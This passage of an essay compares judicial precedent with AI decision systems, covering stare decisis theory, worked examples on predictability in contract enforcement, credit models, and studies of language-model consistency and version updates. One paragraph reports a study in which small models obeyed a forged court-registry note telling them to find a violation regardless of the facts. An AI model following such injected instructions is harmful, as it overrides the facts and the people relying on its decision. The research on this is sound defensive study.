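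Larry Alexander, a law professor, thinks these two conditions hardly restrict judges, as he writes in a chapter for the collection edited by Endicott and colleagues. Suppose a court has ruled, in a case about a pet bear, that wild animals in residential neighbourhoods are a nuisance. A later judge who sympathises with a man who keeps a crocodile could rule that only furry wild animals are a nuisance. This adds a condition to the old rule, but the bear still counts as a nuisance.

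The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter view, on which a judge may not distinguish a case in a way that implies it was wrongly decided. The new fact has to be a better reason for a different result than anything in the original case. A crocodile's lack of fur is not a reason to tolerate it, so the judge would have to follow the bear case. This view seems closer to what conscientious judges do, but it relies on them to be honest about which differences matter.

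### Settled or right

US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defence of stare decisis in his 1932 dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* He wrote that following precedent is usually wise because in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right".

Brandeis made the remark while urging his colleagues to overrule an earlier decision, which he thought was wrong to shield private income from certain government land leases from tax. He defended settled rules on the condition that legislators could correct a serious mistake. When the court misreads the Constitution, they usually can't, because the correction requires an amendment. Brandeis pointed out that after the court struck down a federal income tax, it took 18 years of agitation to secure the amendment that reversed the decision. He lost the vote in 1932, but the court overruled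 the precedent six years later.

Brandeis said little about why settled rules are so valuable, but other writers have explained this as part of the rule of law, the ideal that officials should exercise power under public rules and not as they please. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people can plan their lives only if they can foresee how the government will use its power over them. He compared good laws to signposts, which help travellers without telling them where to go. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to write a legal code and instead decides disputes one at a time. After hundreds of decisions, neither Rex nor his subjects can find a pattern in them.

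*A Deliberative Democratic Theory of Precedent* (Staszewski, 2023) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who started from the intuition that law must be "capable of guiding the behaviour of its subjects". On this view, laws should be general, clear and fairly stable, and should apply only to what people do after the laws are made public. Otherwise people can't learn what the law requires in time to act on it.

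Much like Hayek, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the legal system's job is to provide a predictable environment "within which citizens can optimize their own lives", not necessarily to optimise society. This is their reply to the engineer who finds precedent incomprehensible. A court that looks only for the best result in each dispute considers only plans that have already gone wrong, while a predictable rule also helps the many people whose plans never end up in court.

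### A contract that may not hold

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, many people are each considering a project that costs 60. It returns 100 if the courts enforce the contract behind it, and nothing if they don't. All of the contracts deserve to be enforced, but no court gets every case right.

One court follows a settled rule that enforces 70% of the contracts, and everyone knows in advance which ones. People with the other 30% don't start their projects. Each project that goes ahead gains 40, so the average gain, counting the projects that nobody starts, is:

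0.7 × (100 − 60) = 28

Another court decides every case afresh. It makes fewer mistakes and enforces 80% of the contracts, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones. An 80% chance of receiving 100 is worth paying 60 for, so all the projects go ahead, and the average gain is:

0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20

The second court decides more cases correctly, but the people it governs are worse off because a fifth of them spend 60 and get nothing back. The settled rule is wrong more often, but people who know its mistakes in advance can avoid the losses they would cause. A judge who compared the two courts only by how many cases they got right would choose the one that serves people less well.

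The settled rule's advantage has a limit, though. If the second court enforces a share *q* of the contracts, the average gain is 100*q* − 60, which is more than 28 when *q* is above 88%. Above that share, the settled rule does more harm by discouraging good projects than good by sparing people losses. The example therefore justifies keeping a rule that is somewhat worse than what a court could achieve by starting afresh, but not much worse.

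Where the limit falls depends on how much people have to spend before they learn the result. If the settled rule enforces a share *s* of the contracts, and each project costs *c* and returns *R*, the two courts do equally well when the second one enforces this share:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* ÷ *R*

If the project cost only 20, the second court would do better once it enforced more than 76% of the contracts. Predictability matters most to people who must build the factory before they know whether the court will enforce the contract.

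The calculation also leaves out an advantage of the settled rule, which is that a person who knows a court won't enforce their contract may be able to rewrite it so that the court will. If a third of the people who stayed out could do this at no cost, 80% of the projects would go ahead safely, for an average gain of 32. The second court would then have to enforce more than 92% of the contracts to do better.

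### How far precedent makes courts predictable

The example assumes that everyone knows exactly which contracts the settled rule protects, but precedent rarely gives people such certainty. Hillary Nye, in her chapter in the collection edited by Endicott and colleagues, asks to what extent predictability is a reason to follow precedent. The answer depends partly on how predictable courts become when they follow it.

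One reason for doubt is that judges can distinguish cases. A rule normally makes decisions predictable by treating a whole class of cases in the same way despite their differences, and a judge who distinguishes a precedent does the opposite. Suppose that in the contract example, judges find a reason not to enforce one in ten of the contracts that looked safe. The same 70% of projects go ahead, but only 90% of those get their 100, so the average gain falls from 28 to:

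0.7 × (0.9 × 100 − 60) = 21

That is barely better than the court that decides every case afresh. Modest uncertainty about the rule removes most of the advantage of following precedent.

Barber (2023) argues in *Why Precedent Works* that the legal rules of precedent are often not specific enough to explain why judges feel so constrained by earlier decisions. If he is right, anyone who wants to predict a court's decisions has to know more than its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this. It claims only that precedent makes decisions "replicable", meaning that people can make an informed judgement about how likely an outcome is if they know the legal materials, the accepted ways of reasoning and the general culture the judges come from. An experienced commercial lawyer has this knowledge, but most of the people a court governs do not, and they usually have to pay for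 a lawyer's advice to predict what the court will decide.

Schauer reports that most empirical studies find that the US Supreme Court's past decisions rarely constrain it, even though its opinions constantly cite them. Staszewski concludes that the court's deference to its own precedents can't reliably promote the rule of law, because the court may overrule a decision when it has a "special justification" and the justices will always disagree about what counts as one. He would still keep the practice because it makes judges respond to the arguments of predecessors who saw things differently.

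But the Supreme Court is unusual. It chooses a small number of cases, many because other judges have disagreed about the answer. When a precedent clearly settles a question, people tend to reach an agreement or never quarrel, so precedent often works best where there is no judgment for researchers to study. The lower courts also handle far more cases, and they can't overrule the Supreme Court.

### Why have precedents in the first place?

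Defenders of stare decisis often argue that it would be unfair to disappoint people who rely on past decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument is circular, because people are entitled to expect a court to follow its past decisions only if it has a practice of doing so, or some other good reason to. A company that orders stationery in January may lead the supplier to hope for another order, but it doesn't owe the supplier one. A court could announce that from next year it will decide every case on its merits, and people would stop relying on its earlier decisions. To show that it shouldn't, defenders need to explain why the practice of following precedent is worth having. The contract example gives one reason, since people do better when they can plan.

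Waldron (2012), a legal philosopher at New York University, notes in *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law* that the leading modern works on the rule of law, including those by Hayek, Fuller and Raz, do not discuss precedent, apart from some inconclusive remarks in Hayek's later writing. People can plan around stable, public rules, but a legislature could supply those rules. Waldron therefore looks for a reason why a judge's decision in one dispute should affect anyone else.

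Waldron accepts that courts shouldn't overturn precedents lightly, because people need the law to be reasonably constant. He calls this the principle of constancy, and points out that it presupposes that precedents already exist. His own argument begins with the judge who decides the first case. She has to work out as best she can what the existing law implies for the dispute. She must also base her decision on a general rule that would apply to other people, rather than simply pick a winner. She has this duty whether or not any later judge will follow her.

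The next judge also has a duty, because he and the first judge both act for the legal system. If he ignored her rule whenever he preferred another, it would turn out that she hadn't decided by a general rule. Constancy enters the argument only later, as a reason not to replace the rule too often. In Waldron's account, predictability is therefore just one support for stare decisis, and a court would still have some reason to follow precedents that gave people little help with their plans.

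Stevens (2020) questions part of this argument in *Setting precedents without making norms?* She agrees that judges must decide for reasons and should state them, but doubts that they have a duty to formulate a precise general rule in every precedent they set. Her doubt seems reasonable for new kinds of dispute, where a judge who has seen only one case may write a rule that fits later cases badly. Without such a rule, though, people have less to plan around until courts decide more cases.

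### Living with a bad precedent

Replying to Waldron, Kozel (2012) argues in *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent* that following precedent can also damage the rule of law. People should be able to argue their case before those who govern them and get a proper explanation if they lose. A person with a good argument gets a poor explanation if the judge says only that an earlier court decided otherwise. Precedent can also lead judges to depart from the law they are supposed to apply. If an earlier court misread the Constitution, a judge who follows its decision gives the mistake priority over the text.

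Kozel proposes a general presumption in favour of past decisions that is "meaningful but measured", since he doesn't think judges can work out, one case at a time, whether following a particular decision would be good for the rule of law. The presumption should be strong enough to stop judges from overruling everything they disagree with, but weak enough that somebody with a powerful argument against a bad rule has a real chance of winning.

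The contract example supports him, because a court that drops the 70% rule doesn't have to start deciding every case afresh. It could adopt a new settled rule that enforces 90% of the contracts. Once people had learned the new rule, the average gain would rise from 28 to 36. The main losers would be people who had already spent money on a contract that only the old rule protected. Their losses could be serious, since courts normally apply an overruling to past events as well as future ones. But those losses would happen once, while the old rule would keep discouraging good projects for as long as it lasted.

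### Treating people equally

Fairness is also a reason to follow precedent, even when nobody has made plans based on it. If a court gave one person a remedy, it seems unfair to refuse it to the next person in the same position.

The equality argument is weak when the first decision was wrong. If one person lost a case she should have won, it does her no good for the next person to lose unfairly too. Peters (1996) opens *Foolish Consistency*, his critique of the argument, with Thomas Hobbes's remark about judges that "No mans error becomes his own Law".

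Equality matters more when the law could reasonably have favored either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who unknowingly buys stolen goods, which the original owner then wants back. Neither has done anything wrong, and legal systems differ over who keeps the goods. Once a court has decided for the owner in one case, it would be hard to justify deciding for the buyer in the next, even though it could have favored buyers from the start.

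Schauer thinks that a court following precedent is usually treating *unlike* cases alike, contrary to the familiar maxim about treating like cases alike, because two cases are hardly ever identical. The court ignores some differences, including relevant ones, much as a pass/fail exam gives the same result to an excellent student and a barely adequate one. It needs a reason for ignoring them, and predictability is one of the reasons Schauer offers. Equal treatment therefore depends more on predictability than it first appears to.

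Following precedent matters even when people haven't planned around the law. A pedestrian injured in a road accident probably didn't consider negligence law before her walk, but she could fairly object if a court refused her the compensation it gave last year to someone with the same injuries.

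## Does the comparison with precedent hold for a learned system?

If a bank used a neural network that always gave the same output for the same input, and never changed it, the bank could offer applicants more consistency than a court can. Two applicants with identical files would get the same answer, even if they applied many years apart. But past decisions help people plan only if outsiders can use them to predict the next one.

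### Learning from someone else's decision

The hypothetical applicant whom the network refused with a score of 0.58 might learn that a colleague with the same income and 15% deposit got a mortgage from the same bank. If a court had decided the colleague's case, she could read the opinion, see which facts it relied on and check whether they were true of her. The bank's approval comes with no opinion identifying the facts that decided it. The colleague may have got the loan because of smaller debts, a former address in a better district, or some combination of facts that nobody has put into words.

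Without reasons, outsiders have to infer the rule from the decisions. This is easy if the rule is a single limit on debt, because one approval at 38% of income and one refusal at 42% show roughly where the limit is. It is much harder for a network that combines many facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, so a bank that published 10,000 decisions would leave about 99% of the combinations uncovered.

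*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) tried this kind of inference on human judges. It fitted simple decision rules to individual judges' records and found that several different rules could explain one judge's decisions about equally well. So a record without reasons doesn't settle which rule a judge follows, even when there is plenty of data. Errors also rose sharply when the rules fitted to one judge were applied to the cases of two others. A network has an advantage over a courthouse here, because every applicant faces the same network. What people learn from its past decisions also applies to the next applicant, unless the bank has replaced it.

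The bank could also make the network's decisions predictable without explaining them, by putting a form online where anyone can enter their figures and see the decision they would get. The applicant would learn from it that a higher income would get her the loan but a 20% deposit wouldn't. The bank would have to promise to keep the same network for some months, or the answer might change before she could act on it.

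### Reasons that bind nobody

A bank that uses a language model could attach written reasons to every decision, as courts do. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law article, warns against treating such text as equivalent to a judge's opinion. People accept an opinion as legitimate because they believe it records principled reasoning from the legal sources to the conclusion. Experiments have shown that language models can write persuasive legal prose without following such reasoning.

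Judges don't always follow precedent either. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic war crimes appeal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the briefs made the defendant sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

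The experiment had about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The gap between defendants is harder to dismiss, and so is the fact that the judges didn't mention it in their written reasons. Their explanations were unfaithful by the standard applied earlier to language models.

A judicial opinion that misstates the judge's reasons can still guide people, because later courts apply what it says. If a judge upholds a conviction out of dislike for the defendant but writes that a precedent required it, the next defendant can quote that opinion in court. A language model's stated reasons don't normally carry over to later decisions. Each application starts a fresh run, and the model has no access to what it wrote about the last applicant unless somebody supplies it. This seems a deeper difference from precedent than the gap between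 stated and actual reasons, which can occur with both judges and models.

It is also a difference that engineers can reduce, by giving the model the relevant earlier decisions along with each new file. The model then has to follow them. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this with small, publicly available models and cases about the European Convention on Human Rights. When the researchers reversed the outcome of the authority a question cited, the models changed their own verdicts in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases. That is more than the 13.8% to 23.3% that changed when the researchers merely reworded the question, so the authority did make a difference. (A perfect judge wouldn't switch every time either, because the facts may settle a case whatever the authority held.)

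The same researchers then added a fake note from the court registry telling the model to find a violation regardless of the facts. Five models obeyed it in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. This part of the study used only 30 cases, and larger models may do better. But these models followed a forged instruction more readily than the authority they had been asked about. A bank that put past decisions into a model's file would have to make sure nobody else could add to it.

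### Overruling by accident

A court that overrules a precedent has heard argument about it and announces the change. When a bank retrains its network to include another year of loan records, training adjusts all the weights to fit the old and new records together, and the new version rejects some applications that the old one would have approved. Nobody argued for those reversals, and nobody at the bank knows about them unless someone checks.

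The bank can check the effects of a change much more thoroughly than a court, which can't replay thousands of old disputes under a new rule before overruling a case. Before switching versions, the bank can run last year's 10,000 applications through both and list every decision that changes. If 200 approvals become refusals, mostly for people who recently changed jobs, staff can ask whether the bank should treat job changes that way. They can then publish the change in advance and let anyone who already has a quotation keep the old terms.

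### Old mistakes

Both precedent and training can preserve errors. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 80% of sound applications from most districts but only 60% of equally sound ones from poor districts. A network trained to match their decisions would do best by reproducing the gap, because the training procedure would penalize it for approving sound applicants whom the officers had refused. Training on repayment instead would avoid copying the officers directly, but the data would still leave out everyone they refused.

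A network that has learned an old mistake will also look reliable on a test of consistency. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models labeled 30 items in contracts, giving twelve responses for each item. One small model got 17 items right every time and gave the same wrong label every time for two others. A simple measure of agreement would score those two items as highly as the 17.

Someone who thinks a precedent is wrong can name the case and ask a court to overrule or distinguish it. An applicant can't do this with a neural network, because the influence of one bad loan decision is spread across the weights along with that of thousands of others. The bank could correct the suspect decisions in its records, train a new version and confirm that the gap between districts has closed, but somebody first has to recognise that the decisions were wrong. Successful complaints would be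 a good way to find them, but they help only if the bank feeds them back into the training data as well as granting the loan.

### A model that followed the law

These defects concern how a bank might build and run its system, not whether a language model can follow precedent. Two experiments suggest that a model can follow it more strictly than judges do.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to judges, with the same variations in precedent and sympathy. The model responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges (31, by Posner and Saran's count) had done the opposite. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model.

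Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Some of its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts, but always as legally irrelevant.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) used an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2024) ran on 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law applied to a fictitious car accident that happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, between two people who lived in the other state. Some judges were told to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a clear rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others were told to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

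*Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that the judges followed the clear rule about 77% of the time and the standard less than 50%. Many of those who should have applied the standard seem to have used the accident's location anyway. Even under the clear rule, the judges were less predictable than Spamann and Klerman had expected.

GPT-5 followed the law every time under both approaches, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while the judges followed it 52% of the time overall. That total is a little unfair to the judges. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but warns that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The gap under the clear rule, 100% to 77%, is therefore better evidence that the model is more reliable. Federal judges also have law clerks to look up technical points like this one.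 The original study was published before GPT-5 came out, so it may have been in the model's training data.

### Is a stricter judge a better judge?

Posner and Saran doubt that the comparison holds. In *Judge AI*, they argue that judges' readiness to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result is a strength. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, picked out their other argument, that GPT-4o decided like law students and so must be a worse judge than professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking the audience whether they would want law students as judges.

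Posner and Saran had Anthropic's Claude write the summary of the first paper, which they then edited lightly. Claude suggested that a strict AI judge could be useful in cases that call for strict rules, and they added a note saying they were sceptical that there are many such cases.

The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems, because professionals may not be better than students at every part of judging. They are surely better at many parts, such as running a trial or spotting a lying witness, but experience might also make a judge quicker to act on sympathies that the law tells her to ignore. In the war crimes case, the sympathetic details had nothing to do with whether the lower court was right.

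The model's strictness also helps people making plans, like the people with contracts in the previous section, because a judge who makes exceptions for sympathetic parties is harder to predict. People want flexibility when the rule fits their case badly. A refused mortgage applicant with an unusual history might prefer a loan officer who can make an exception, while most other applicants would do better with a rule they could check in advance. Posner and Saran's doubts are reasons to keep a human appeal for unusual cases, but they don't show that following rules strictly is a bad way to decide ordinary ones.

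Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise another use of language models in judging. Some judges have begun asking models what ordinary people understand a legal text to mean. In a case Posner described, a federal appeals judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Advocates hope such answers will make judging more objective. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge still has to make discretionary choices to get from a model's output to an ordinary meaning, and that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement. They also object that nobody gave the people whose writing trained the model authority to decide what the law means.

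The last objection would apply even to a perfectly consistent model. It resembles Lazar's point that making good decisions doesn't give anyone the right to make them. The objection is weaker against a bank, which people don't expect to be democratic, than against a court.

Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, support the first objection with a small test. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions that the US Supreme Court had decided in recent cases on abortion and affirmative action. The two models largely agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. Both models also reversed their answers every time the researchers presented a standard counterargument that any first-year law student could have made. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", according to which value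 judgements removed from one stage of a decision reappear at another. For example, if a model follows its instructions strictly, whoever writes the instructions does much of the judging.

### The same question, asked again

The Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge, James Shull, for deciding a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, think language models resemble him in hard cases. They collected 500 federal appeals decisions in which the three judges had split two to one. They had a model summarise each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the best arguments for each side. They then asked three leading models of the time who should win each case, repeating the question 20 times with the same text and with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

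A model counted as unstable on a question if it didn't pick the same winner all 20 times. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%), although its randomness setting couldn't be turned down. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found nothing unsound in either answer, and concluded that the model had given different weight to the same arguments.

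The companies keep the details of their models private, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess at the cause. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A company's servers may split the work differently from one run to the next, and in a close case a tiny difference might change the answer.

The percentages make the problem look larger than it would be for two people with identical cases. If a model gives its more common answer a share *s* of the time, two runs disagree with this probability:

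2 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

If a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and the other in 30%, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. This rate can't exceed 50%, and it is below 10% for a question where the model changed its answer once in 20 runs. So across all 500 questions, two runs would disagree at most about 5% of the time for Claude 3.5, 22% for GPT-4o, and 25% for Gemini 1.5.

A bank or court could lower these figures by running the model 21 times on each case and taking the majority answer. With *s* at 70%, the majority would match the more common answer about 97% of the time, and two identical cases would get different results only about 5% of the time. Voting does little when the model's answers are evenly split, but a system could flag close votes and pass those cases to a person.

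Posner would approve of that, because he said in his lecture that he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" if a close case has to come down to chance.

Even a vote doesn't help if the answer depends on wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a study by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found the models' answers unreliable. An earlier study by Hoffman and Arbel had used the same number of scenarios but only 20 paraphrases of each. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording hardly changed a model's overall accuracy but moved its errors from one question to another. On some tests, the models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of the questions.

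An applicant would care more about the decisions that switch than about the total. Two people in the same circumstances rarely describe them in the same words, and a bank that judges free text could treat them differently because one wrote "I was let go" and the other "my contract ended". A form with fixed fields removes much of this risk, which may be a good reason to keep language models out of the decision itself.

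Some recent models give more consistent verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families judged ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine. Ten pairs are too few to measure a low rate of changed verdicts, such as 5%.

The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the questions in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%,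 and the best model scored 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures, a skill that matters little for a loan file of figures and text. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that leading models had improved significantly on the test in six months. The results still show why a bank shouldn't infer from a high accuracy score that its system treats like cases alike.

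This is consistent with GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident question. Anyone could answer that question by applying a stated rule to a few facts, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose cases that had divided experienced judges.

### Are human judges more consistent?

On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard cases, judges were less consistent than the models. When a panel splits two to one, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, so two judges picked at random from the panel would reach different results 67% of the time. Even Gemini 1.5 disagreed with itself far less often. But the researchers picked these cases because the judges had split, and appeals panels are often unanimous. They also compared each model with itself, while the judges were different people. The fairer comparison is between different models, which reached different answers on 21% to 30% of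 the questions.

The models' answers matched the courts' decisions much less often. GPT-4o picked the winning side 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. A litigant trying to forecast a hard appeal would have done about as well by flipping a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have slanted the cases, since the courts had full briefs and records.

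The evidence on sentencing is more favorable to the models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and judges chose, and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. This is not enough to support the article's suggestion that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately, because a machine that always returned the judges' average would score perfectly even if the judges were all too harsh. The result is more persuasive as evidence of consistency, because a defendant's sentence from one of these models would have depended less on which judge happened to be sitting that day.

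Human courts are less uniform than the theory of precedent suggests, and a single well-run model could be more uniform than they are. But courts also have ways of dealing with their disagreements. A dissenting judge publishes her reasons, the loser can appeal, and a higher court can settle the point for everyone. When a model gives two applicants different answers to the same question, they will probably never find out.

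### Published rules and collected cases

AI developers have begun to publish something like a body of law for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, states how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a business that builds on the model, or a user, and illustrates many of its rules with sample requests and good and bad replies. These samples work a little like precedents, because a reader can use them to infer how the model should respond to a similar request.

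In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting rules, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. It keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be so severe that predictability matters most, such as requests for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to adopt the reading that makes the document most coherent, much as many judges say they do with a line of precedents.

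Posner and Saran defend human judges with much the same argument for judgement. Anthropic at least says openly what it is giving up. Both documents also explain many of their rules, and anyone can read them before using a model, so they partly meet the need for public reasons.

A court's holding becomes law when the court announces it, but a document like the Model Spec describes what the developer is aiming for, and training brings the model only partly into line with it. Someone who plans around the text may find that the model does something else. In 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values such as fairness to customers and profit. The models diverged significantly in over 70,000 of them. Some divergence was to be expected, since many of the models came from different companies with different rules,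 but the researchers also found that it often pointed to gaps and contradictions in the rules themselves.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) tests two methods, both borrowed from law, for getting different interpreters to apply rules more consistently. The first is to rewrite rules that interpreters have read differently. The second is to give interpreters principles for applying a rule, like those courts use to read statutes. Both methods made the interpreters' judgements significantly more uniform on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

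Other researchers have gone beyond written rules and given models decided cases. Chen and Zhang, at the University of Washington, call their method case law grounding. To decide whether an online community would allow a post, for example, the system finds similar posts that the community has already ruled on and shows them to a language model along with the new one. In four of the five groups they studied, decisions based on cases matched the group's own judgements significantly more often than decisions based on the written rules alone. The test measured agreement with the group, so it doesn't show whether a member could have foreseen the result.

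A lender could adapt the method. For each application, the system would retrieve the most similar past decisions, along with the reasons staff had approved for them. It would either follow those decisions or send the file to a loan officer, who would have to record why the new case was different. The system would then add the officer's decision to the collection. Applicants could cite past decisions, and the lender could mark a bad one as overruled so that the system stopped retrieving it.

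The result would depend on how the search measures similarity, much as the crocodile's case depended on whether fur matters. If the search matched people by former address, the applicant who once lived in a poor district would get a file full of other former residents' refusals.

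## What does predictability cost in performance?

An engineer might wonder why any lender would decide new applications by looking up old ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask why anyone would "bind the future to the past, when technology is always improving", and answer by explaining what courts are for. But learned systems often improve every few months and legal rules don't, so the objection applies more strongly to a bank than to a judge.

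The engineering objection to requiring predictability is that it gives up performance that a freer or newer design would deliver. Designers gain this extra performance, called technological leverage, by letting a system use whatever method works best. Giving it up also hurts people. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and a better model would get one more in every hundred right, keeping the old model means 1,000 extra wrong decisions each year. Some of these are refusals of people who would have repaid. Those applicants are less likely to complain than people upset by a change, because nobody tells them that a better model would have accepted them.

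There is also more performance to give up than there used to be. In 2025, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues) launched a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables, such as loan records with a row for each borrower. Gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, was still a strong contender. By October 2026, LightGBM, a popular version of gradient boosting, ranked 25th of 99 methods, according to the copy of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten consisted entirely of highly optimised automatic systems and tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions about a new one straight away.

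The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a method should win ten out of eleven comparisons. The top method, Kumo-Tabular, led LightGBM by 547 points, so it should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. A bank that promised in mid-2025 to keep its credit model for five years would have been unable to adopt these improvements.

The objection combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that keeping a system's old behaviour means giving up better models, and the second is that limiting designers to models people can understand reduces accuracy.

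### When a more accurate model lets more errors through

Suppose a bank's model handles 100 equally common kinds of case and gets 90 of them right. The staff have learned which ten it gets wrong and decide those themselves, so they prevent every error. The bank then installs a model that gets 95 right. Staff already check two of the five kinds it gets wrong, but the old model got the other three right, so nobody checks them. The new model is more accurate, but errors in three kinds of case now go uncaught, where none did before.

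This lasts until the staff relearn what to check. After that they need to check only five kinds of case, and the bank is better off than before. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how long the relearning took. If the bank sees one case of each kind a day and staff need 60 days to discover the new errors, 180 wrong decisions get through. The staff then save five checks a day. If a wrong decision does as much harm as 20 checks cost, the saving takes this long to make up for the errors:

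180 × 20 ÷ 5 = 720 days

A bank that made a change like this every year would never catch up. But the old behaviour was valuable only because people had learned it. If nobody had been checking the old model's decisions, uncaught errors would have fallen from ten to five on the first day.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, demonstrated the effect in a game. Online workers had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer without the advice earned nothing. Workers who always accepted the advice would break even on average, so they could make money only by learning where the system failed, for example on blue squares.

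Halfway through, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. Players did better than before if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than players whose system had never improved. Players found out immediately whether each decision was right. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, so relearning would probably take much longer in a bank.

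Outsiders can also learn how a system tends to decide. A mortgage broker may discover that one bank readily accepts people who have just changed jobs, and send such clients there. If an update reverses that pattern, these clients pay for valuations and are then refused, even if the new model is better on average.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining turns correct decisions into wrong ones. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. For one kind of credit-risk model, retraining on more data clearly improved predictions, but the score was only 66%, so the new model got about a third of the old one's correct cases wrong. This result probably overstates the problem for a real bank. The old model had learned from just 200 examples and the new one from 5,000, so some of the old model's correct answers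 must have been luck.

### What changes when a language model is updated

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in several families of small language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The table shows their results for two updates on a test of academic multiple-choice questions and a test of school maths problems.

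| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers that became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | School maths | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School maths | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Gemma's accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose by 14 points, but it now missed a quarter of the questions it used to get right. Many of those earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and got most of the questions wrong.

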